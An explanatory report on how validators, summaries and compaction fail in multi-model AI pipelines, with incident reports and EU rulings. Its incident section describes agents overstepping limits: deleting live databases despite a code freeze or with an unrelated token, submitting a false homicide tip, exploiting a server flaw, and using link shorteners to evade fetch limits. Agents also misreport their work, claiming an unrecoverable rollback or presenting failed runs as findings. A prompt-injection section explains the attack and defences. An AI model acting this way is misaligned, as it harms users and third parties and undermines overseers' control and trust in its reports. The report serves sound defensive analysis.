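Self-preference can't explain these results, since the same model wrote both proposals in every pair. One cause seems to be that the models applied the wrong criterion. The rubric told researchers not to focus on how well each proposal answered its research question. The models received the same rubric but often judged the answer anyway, mainly when both proposals responded to the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 with the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on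 those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

Eighteen pairs is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that a validator that consistently applies the wrong criterion can do worse than chance, and that more reasoning won't necessarily fix this. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, but no other model improved in both of the formats the team tried.

Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Builders can run this check without expert labels, because a judge that changes its verdict when the order changes must be wrong at least once.

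A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a proper chance. By the reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote relatively little and could not search the web. The objection is a reasonable argument against treating 60% as the limit of what models can do. It matters less for a business chain, where a validator usually gets even less time.

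A much larger study from other fields points to the same conclusion. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports on a study in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Model judges agreed only weakly with those ratings. Letting the judges look up related material or asking them to act as a scientist made little difference.

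Training on the ratings worked much better. After this training, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, beat the strongest general models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. A company with a few thousand labelled decisions may therefore get a better validator by training a small model on them than by paying for the best general one. But the trained model will also learn the labellers' biases, and the scientists who gave these ratings favoured ideas that resembled their own.

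### What each validator can detect

A judging model is only one kind of validator. The table shows how six kinds apply to an online shop's refunds. A formal rule checker is a program that works out whether a decision follows from rules written in logic.

| Validator | An error it would catch | An error it would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | The amount is missing | The amount is wrong but still a valid number |
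| Test that runs the output | New refund code pays a test claim twice | A fault that no test claim triggers |
| Lookup in a trusted record | The amount differs from the order | Anything the record doesn't contain, such as the lamp's condition |
| Formal rule checker | The form shows a claim on day 20, and the limit is 14 days | The form has the wrong delivery date |
| Model with the photo | The photo shows a box and no lamp | A photo that both models misread |
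| Model with only the summary | The summary contradicts the policy | The summary is false but fits the policy |

A check written in code is reliable but narrow. An order lookup will catch practically every wrong price, but it can't tell whether a lamp is intact. A model can catch many kinds of errors, including ones the builder didn't think of, but it catches only some of each kind, and the builder has to find out how many.

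A good argument for using models anyway is that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. For example, finding every board member of a large company may take a long search, but confirming one name takes a single look at the company's website. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks of this kind.

Running the output helps a checker even more. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed each other's work. The agents checked studies reliably when they ran the code behind them. At the laboratory that started the experiment, about a third of the 62 agents openly withdrew or amended a claim before publishing it, making 32 corrections altogether. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files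 that produced them, so a reviewer could trace a figure instead of judging whether it looked plausible. The conditions were favourable because the experiments were small enough for agents to rerun, and the number of corrections doesn't show how many errors remained.

Access to the logs also matters when an agent misunderstands its own results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The write-up alone would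 appear to show a clear and fairly interesting result, but a validator with the logs could count the empty answers and find the limit that caused them.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) give another reason not to rely on an agent's own report. The agents they tested achieved at most 15% of the gains from a training method that human researchers invented, and the article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Similarly, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer of papers "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviewers who had the underlying material as well as the papers identified three ways the research had failed.

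Checking an output can be as hard as producing it. A second model that checks whether a blurred photo shows a broken lamp has to do exactly what the first one did. A model that judges a research proposal has to predict how the research will turn out. In such cases, the validator has no natural advantage over the model it checks, and errors that both models make do the most damage.

Even a weak validator can save more money than it costs. Suppose a shop pays 1,000 refunds averaging €100 and loses €2,000 because 20 of them are wrong. A model that catches 8 of the 20 saves €800. If it also rejects 10 good claims, and each of the 18 rejections takes €5 of staff time, the rejections cost €90. Running the model at 2 cents a claim costs another €20, so the shop still saves €690 overall. The calculation changes if managers take the model's approval as proof and drop a check that caught more errors.

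### People as reviewers

Models are usually judged against people, but people also make many mistakes. Meta's trained contractors missed almost half of the hijacked accounts in its test. The 77% estimate for human experts on research proposals applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for strong confidence and a large gap in scores.

Before any selection or discussion, researchers agreed with each other on which proposal was better 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time overall and 68% of the time on judgements made with strong confidence, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. A second expert was therefore about as likely to disagree with the first as to agree on an ordinary pair of proposals.

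Some of the disagreements arose because one person had misread the text. Others were real differences of opinion about which techniques would work. If experts disagree this much, a model's "false acceptance" may only reflect which expert the builder asked. This is less of a problem for the lamp shop, because whether a lamp is broken is a matter of fact.

People who work with a usually reliable system may also stop checking it properly, which researchers call over-reliance. If 2% of claims are wrong, a reviewer sees an average of 49 correct claims for every wrong one, and may begin to approve them without checking them. The high approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests fits this pattern, but the rate could also be high because nearly all the requests were harmless.

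A company can tell these explanations apart by adding claims it knows to be wrong to the reviewers' queue and showing a model's approval on half of them. If reviewers miss more of the claims marked as approved, the mark is making them less careful. The company could then have reviewers decide before they see the model's verdict, though this takes more of their time.

A person can add a lot to a chain even if a model is the better checker on its own. Suppose a model validator catches 60 of 100 wrong claims. A second model with similar blind spots might find 5 of the remaining 40. A person who catches only half of all wrong claims, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would find 20 of those 40.

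## Tests of summaries passed to a decision step

A decision step that receives only a summary can't weigh what the summary leaves out. If two different cases produce the same summary, it has no basis for treating them differently:

if S(x₁) = S(x₂), then D(S(x₁)) = D(S(x₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the original files, S is the component that writes the summary, and D is the decision step. S determines which differences between cases reach D, so it makes part of the decision before D runs. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the same loss of information in agents that summarise their history to save space, a process called compaction.

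### Four faults in one short report

Suppose a lift engineer sends this invented report to the office that manages a building:

"Two of the four brake pads are worn. The cause may be a misaligned cable, but I could not confirm this. Until I return on the 14th, the lift is safe for loads up to 300 kg."

A model summarises the report, and another component decides whether the lift stays open and how urgent the repair is.

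| Fault | Summary | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Two of four brake pads are worn, possibly because of a misaligned cable. The lift is safe until the 14th. | The lift carries full loads |
| Added fact | Two of four brake pads are worn, possibly because of a misaligned cable, and the engineer has ordered new ones. The lift is safe up to 300 kg until the 14th. | Nobody orders the pads |
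| Lost uncertainty | A misaligned cable has worn two of the four brake pads. The lift is safe up to 300 kg until the 14th. | The office pays for a cable repair and looks for no other cause |
| Changed emphasis | The lift is safe for loads up to 300 kg until the engineer returns on the 14th. Two of four brake pads show wear, possibly from a misaligned cable. | The repair gets a low priority |

Checking each claim against the report would catch the invented order for new pads but miss the problem with the last summary, because every statement in it is true. Real summaries often combine several of these faults.

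### Care records with the gender swapped

When social workers in England assess older people for care, they write a short description of each person's needs. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) took 617 of these descriptions from a London council and used a model to write a second version of each with only the gender changed. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024, and the other two, BART and T5, from 2019.

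Gemma's summaries described men and women differently. They used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man went to hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women in the words or themes it used.

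Rickman chose such pairs as illustrations, and any single pair could differ by chance because the models' output varies at random. The totals are better evidence and show a smaller gap. Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women. The main faults were omission and changed emphasis, and very little of the gap came from invention. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases, across all the summaries, of a diagnosis that was not in the original.

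Councils allocate care by need, so a woman whose summary understates her illness might wait longer or receive less help. Rickman didn't measure this, and nobody made care decisions from the summaries. An in-person assessment might also correct a misleading first impression. The records were only 200 to 500 words long, and newer models may behave differently.

*Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a later article that discusses the study, concludes that choosing a model is itself a clinical decision. That seems right, given how much Gemma and Llama 3 differed. But the article also says that Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional sensitivity and anxiety, which doesn't match Rickman's figures. Gemma used more mental-health terms for men, and BART was the model that used "emotional" more often for women.

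Some evidence suggests that differences in wording can change a model's decision. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with physicians on more than 6,000 scenarios about what care a patient needs. When the researchers changed the patient's gender or the tone of the text, but not the clinical situation, the models' recommendations shifted more than the physicians' did. A model at the end of a chain may therefore react to a difference that a doctor would ignore. However, the researchers altered the case descriptions directly, so the result doesn't show how much a summariser's wording matters.

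### Broader claims and lost doubt

Summaries can also claim more than their sources. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It counted a conclusion as broad if it described a result as true of a group without saying how much of the group it applied to, stated the result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

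One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". A component that chose treatments from this summary would not have the doses, the length of the trial or the comparison with a placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When models summarized those abstracts, 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts. The paper reporting these results describes this as "almost 5 times as likely", but odds aren't probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high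 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the experts' rate.

The measure also gives a change of tense the same weight as a missing dose, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true. The result is still a reason for caution when using such summaries to make decisions. Most of the models produced more broad summaries when told not to introduce inaccuracies. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 in 100 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

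Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether newer models preserve uncertainty when they rewrite text. Five models, most of them small, rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and a judging model compared how certain the two versions sounded. The share of rewrites that changed the level of certainty ranged from 12.5%, when GPT-5.4 nano simplified radiology findings for patients, to 75%, when a Gemini 3.1 model rewrote scientific findings as news. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

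People agreed only weakly on which of two texts sounded more certain, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the judging model matched the consensus better than the average person did.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined Japanese video transcripts that a model had shortened before a check for medical misinformation. Shortening tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones survived more often. Informal doubt, such as a customer's "I think", may therefore be less likely to reach the decision step than formal doubt, such as an engineer's "possibly".

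### Text that passes through several models

Several experiments have been inspired by the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), models passed texts along a chain, and biases that were barely noticeable in one output built up over many. Properties such as toxicity and length drifted towards particular levels. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly used translation and found that chains with more languages or models often distorted the information more.

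Damage doesn't necessarily grow at a steady rate. Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrase radiology sentences and found that 20% expressed more certainty after one pass and 40% after five. If each pass had affected a fifth of the sentences still intact, the figure after five would have been 67%. With scientific findings, most of the change came on the first pass, so even a chain with a single summary can do considerable damage.

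Adjusting the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, doesn't reliably prevent this. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and *LLM as a Broken Telephone* also recommends controlling temperature. But Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more often when they always chose the most likely next word, as they effectively do at temperature 0.

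### Agents that summarise their own history

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 recent models could summarize an agent's history. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run of each partway through, and replaced its history with a summary about a tenth as long. The agent then completed 56.7% of the tasks on average across the 12 models, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of them. The agent could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed, so one wasted action could cause a failure, and some of the loss may have little to do with the summaries.

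The results depended heavily on what the agent could still look up. On coding tasks, success rose from 64% when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 86% when it came three-quarters of the way through, because the finished work was in the files. On web research, where most of the evidence existed only in the history, success fell from 53% to 35%. Summaries presented a tentative finding as settled in 57% of runs that stopped too early and 46% of runs that ran out of actions.

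An agent can also finish its task while breaking the user's rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier and more frequent compaction made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long tasks. But in a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth about two. The mix of models may explain part of the increase, since the GPT models dropped more rules than Claude and probably wrote more of the later summaries.

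In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Only the first kind is necessary for an agent to continue. The cheating in the programming test began before the first summary, so lost rules didn't explain it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied failed agent runs, did connect a lost rule to an action in *Lost in Context Compaction*. A user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, the agent received a message to continue that did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The rule was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30.

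Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't (37%). When the user restated the rule after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The agent was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025. A stronger model might have asked before deleting anything.

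Rules can also weaken when one agent hands work to another. In one condition of *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a summary left a later agent responsible for an unresolved approval. The restriction failed in 34.2% of 120 trials, and an agent took the forbidden action in 30.8%. If all of those actions followed from the restriction failing, about nine in ten failures led to a violation.

### How often a summary changes the decision

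Most studies of summaries score only the text. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, also measured the decisions based on them. They had models reduce management's discussion of results from 300 quarterly filings by large American companies, and 297 earnings calls, to 20 bullet points each, about 4% of the original length. Two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then used either the summary or the full text to estimate the chances that the company's shares would fall, stay roughly level or rise in the next quarter. A decision counted as flipped if the summary and the full text led to different most likely outcomes.

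| What the decision models read | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| A summary written to preserve context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| One of two such summaries, chosen after checks against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The first row shows how often the decision models made different decisions on the same input. Beyond that baseline, plain summaries changed about a quarter of the decisions on filings and about a fifth of those on calls.

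Some flips may come from tiny shifts between two nearly equal outcomes, so the team also measured how far the probabilities moved:

distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

where p and q are the probabilities of each outcome based on the source and the summary. If the source gives 20%, 50% and 30%, and the summary gives 10%, 30% and 60%, the distance is half of 10 + 20 + 30, or 30 points. For filings, the average was 15 points after a plain summary and 5 points after a second reading of the original.

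The decisions changed partly because the summaries left out context. Facts that qualify a headline result, such as a caveat or a comparison with last year, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the plain summaries. Adding the missing context facts back restored the original decision in 37% of the cases where it had flipped. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored it in 16–19%, so perhaps half of the recovery came from the context.

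On one earnings call, for example, management at the defence company Lockheed Martin said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a missile-defence project, was fluid and impossible to quantify yet. They also warned that older programmes might still cause losses. One summary listed Golden Dome as part of the "main new upside" and left out the warning. With that summary, the outcome Gemini rated most likely changed from level to a rise.

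A summary can change a decision for the better, because the decision based on the full text may have been wrong. Lee and colleagues also tested summaries in a commercial forecasting product. With the checked summaries, the correlation between predicted and actual returns was 8.3% higher than with the full documents and 23.8% higher than with plain summaries. This means the correlation was about 12.5% lower with plain summaries than with the full documents. The checked summaries may have helped by removing clutter. The paper gives only relative changes, over three quarters of disclosures, so the real gain could be small.

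*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Medical notes that Gemma 4 wrote from distorted summaries scored at most 0.12 points lower on a five-point scale than notes it wrote from neutrally reworded summaries. The distortions may have done little harm, but a whole-document score can also miss one wrong diagnosis that would change the treatment.

Lee and colleagues' method could answer the question Rickman left open. Researchers could give the summaries of the gender-swapped records to care managers, or to a decision model, and compare the hours of care they recommend for each pair. Swapping the gender in the summaries themselves would separate the effect of what the summariser wrote from any bias in the decision step.

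### Free text or structured fields

Fields make some of these faults easier to prevent. If the lift office's form has a required field for the load limit, software can detect when it is empty, whereas a free-text summary can omit the limit without any sign that it is missing. Fields also reduce the effect of emphasis, because a rule treats the load limit the same way wherever it appears. They are also easy to log, so the office can count how many lifts it keeps open with worn brakes.

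But the builder has to decide in advance which facts matter. If the engineer mentions a burning smell and the form has no place for it, every summary will omit it.

Doubtful cases cause the most trouble because the next component treats a forced answer as established, as *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues. In the lift report, "cause: cable" would present the engineer's guess as a fact, much as "damaged: true" did in the refund example. Meta's "inconclusive" rating passes the doubt on to the decision engine, which still needs a sensible rule for handling it.

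The best-tested compromise is to keep the free-text summary and add a separate record of the information that must be preserved. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing rule into a list, which the software attached to the summary. The list contained 90–95% of the rules, while ordinary summaries kept 1–12% on average, depending on the type of session. In a test with two possible answers, the list raised the share of answers that followed the rule from about 54% to 93–96%. This method works because the builder knows beforehand that users' rules matter, so it would not preserve a detail the builder hadn't anticipated, such as a smell of burning.

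### Remedies and what they miss

The cheapest remedy is a more specific prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a general instruction to avoid inaccuracy had the opposite effect, but Lee and colleagues cut flips on filings by about ten percentage points by telling the model to keep the comparisons and caveats that affect the decision. Adding the check against the source made no further significant difference, and on earnings calls it nearly doubled the cost.

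Linking each claim in a summary to a passage in the source helps catch added facts. Code can confirm that a quoted passage exists, and a person or a model can judge whether it supports the claim. Links help much less with omissions, since a load limit missing from the summary has no link to check. Comparing two summaries, as Lee and colleagues' agent did, can reveal a fact missing from one of them but may not reveal a fact missing from both.

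An "uncertain" value helps only if the model uses it when it should. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports from engineers leave the cause of a fault open. If the model marks 80 of these as uncertain, along with 45 clear ones, staff have 125 reports to read and 20 guesses still go through as facts. None of these studies measured how often a model makes either error in a working chain, so a builder would have to label some cases and count the errors.

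A decision step that receives both a summary and its source may not check one against the other. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested models that give a decision without first writing out any reasoning. The main one, Jev, was given a log of events and a one-line summary of the current state. It accepted 91% of correct summaries but rejected only 62% of out-of-date ones. Qwen3.8-27B, which reasoned first, rejected 95% of the out-of-date summaries. A company that sends the full source should therefore also use a model that can compare it with the summary.

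Another option is to let the decision step ask for more information. Salle and colleagues tried something similar: they saved the agent's full history to a file and told the agent where it was. Scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on one test. The scores mostly didn't measure whether the agent followed the user's rules, so the file may have helped it follow them. But an agent will look for missing information only if it has some sign that something is missing. A component that reads "The lift is safe until the 14th" has no reason to ask about weight unless the builder makes it ask about load limits every time.

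A summary is easiest to check while the original is still available. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes judging an agent's summary against its source during compaction, because each summary also becomes the input for the next one. In the forecasting product, Lee and colleagues use the original document whenever a disagreement about its summary remains unresolved.

Builders can measure the problem in their own chains by running a few hundred past cases through the decision step three times, twice with the original and once with the summary. If the decision changes in 6% of cases between the two runs with the original and in 25% with the summary, the summary probably causes most of the difference. The cases that changed are the best place to look for facts the summariser should have kept.

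## Incident reports and court rulings

Incident reports describe errors that reached real people, websites or data. A good one traces a single failure through a chain step by step, which surveys and usage records rarely allow. But a failure is reported only if someone notices it and decides to publish it. Court rulings are rarer, and they decide who is legally responsible for what a chain did.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

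On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real murder during an automated test. The model was making up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page concerned an unsolved killing and had a form for tips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model filled in the form as a possible witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, but the website contained no description of the killer.

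Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Whether a false murder tip counts as "destructive" is debatable, though the headline of Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) implies that it does. The model had to settle this by itself, and no later component blocked the form. A browser tool that blocked all form submissions would have stopped it, however "destructive" was interpreted.

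A spam filter limited the damage. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the police found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. This was partly luck, since spam filters are not designed to detect invented witnesses.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". Both views are reasonable, but detectives could have followed a false lead for 81 days if the filter had let the tip through.

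The same report describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it should stop. The shortened links show how a validator can have too little information, since a check that reads only the address the model supplies can't determine where a shortened link leads.

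Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic withholds the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check its judgement that the impact was minimal. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. By his account, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

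The freeze existed only as text in the model's input. Nothing between the model and the database enforced it, so the software carried out the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

The agent's report on the damage was wrong too. It told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. A user who believed the agent would have given up recoverable records. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many news stories repeated this. Models produce such explanations when asked, and they aren't good evidence of what caused the command.

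A coding agent did more damage in April 2026, when it deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software to car-rental companies, according to an account by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, in nine seconds.

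Several safeguards were missing. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave access to everything else. Railway's interface deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Railway's backups were on the same volume, and the newest other copy was three months old. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while critics replied that PocketOS should have protected the token and kept a recent backup elsewhere. Both sides have a point, because fixing any of these problems would have prevented or reduced the loss. Railway later recovered the data and changed the interface to delay deletions.

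Lemkin and Crane noticed the damage quickly because their data had disappeared. The false police tip went unnoticed for ten weeks, probably because nothing crashed and the test recorded a form that the model had filled in successfully.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two missiles struck a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using Maven, a platform powered by Palantir's software that brings together intelligence and helps select targets. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

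Much of the public information about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises its findings: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed. Other press accounts mention ignored warnings. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

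If these reports are right, the chain began with an outdated record, which software turned into a recommendation. The people who should have caught the error either lacked newer evidence or didn't use it. A reviewer who compared the recommendation with the same old images would have found that they matched.

Some headlines go beyond this evidence. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI, and the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* says in its title that investigators named Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike. In their text, both articles describe the AI as one of several contributing factors.

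Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. These statements are compatible with Bloomberg's account, because a program can work as designed on outdated data and a person can make the final decision by approving a bad recommendation.

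A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone had to consider each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners had presumably prepared some targets in advance. It would be more useful to know how long the reviewer of the school site had and what was on their screen, but neither is public.

In March, the Pentagon opened an investigation into the Iran school strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by late November, although some of its staff reportedly knew within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible.

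What role, if any, a language model played in this strike is unknown. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Maven also uses other kinds of AI, such as image recognition, so "over-reliance on AI" may refer to those instead.

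### Text that a model takes for an instruction

As far as anyone has reported, none of these incidents involved an attacker. A chain that reads emails, web pages or documents from strangers is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the data as if it were an instruction.

It happens because a language model receives the builder's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a retrieved page as text in the same input. Models are trained to give the builder's instructions priority, but they don't always do so. In the lamp shop, a customer could write a complaint that includes a sentence addressed to the model. The danger depends on what the model can do. A model that only writes a summary may write a false one, while a model with access to the payment system and the customer list could pay out money or send private data to a stranger.

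A filter that looks for suspicious text helps, but attackers can try again. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63). A real attacker can also learn from failed attempts, so the true chance may be higher.

The stronger defense is to prevent the component that reads untrusted text from choosing actions. In the lamp shop, one model would read the complaint and have no tools. It would return a few fields, each with a fixed set of values, such as "damaged: yes, no or cannot tell". Code, or a second model that never receives the customer's text, would then decide what to do. The refund amount would come from the order record, and the money could go only to the card used to buy the lamp.

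An injected instruction could still put a false value in a field, such as changing "no" to "yes" to win an undeserved refund, but the design prevents it from starting a different action, such as emailing out the customer list. This protection weakens if the reading model can also pass on free text, because a summary may carry the instruction to a component that has tools.

The separation also makes a system less flexible, because an agent that must read a web page to choose its next step can't easily fix its plan in advance. In 2025, researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich tested a system called CaMeL, in which one model plans using only the user's request and another, without tools, reads the untrusted data. Software also tracks where each value came from and blocks actions that break a security policy. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84%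 for a system without these defences. That seems a modest loss for a chain that handles money or private records.

### The SCHUFA ruling

When a chain harms someone, the builder of each component can blame another. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a version of this problem on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

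The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article applies under three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is low.

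The Court was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might never get an explanation, because the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency could say it had made no decision.

A second ruling, in February 2025, addressed what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the procedure had used their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

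### When a person signs off a summary

Suppose a bank's model summarizes each loan application in a paragraph that ends with a recommendation, and a loan officer reads the paragraph and signs. If officers follow almost every recommendation to refuse, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that the decision was made when the model wrote the summary. The officer's signature would not take the case outside Article 22. If another company supplied the summaries, it might have legal duties towards applicants it has never dealt with.

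The comparison is inexact because the Court ruled on a numerical score from a separate company, not on a summary. If the bank runs the model itself, the usual question is whether the officer's involvement is real enough that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. A summary without a recommendation is an even harder case, because it can steer the officer by leaving something out, and nobody could measure how often the officer followed it.

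The Court also set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a high acceptance rate alone wouldn't prove that officers sign without thinking. The bank could strengthen its case by showing that its officers open the original application, have time to read it and sometimes overrule the model for reasons they record.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whom Uber had removed from its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and treated the removals as automated decisions.
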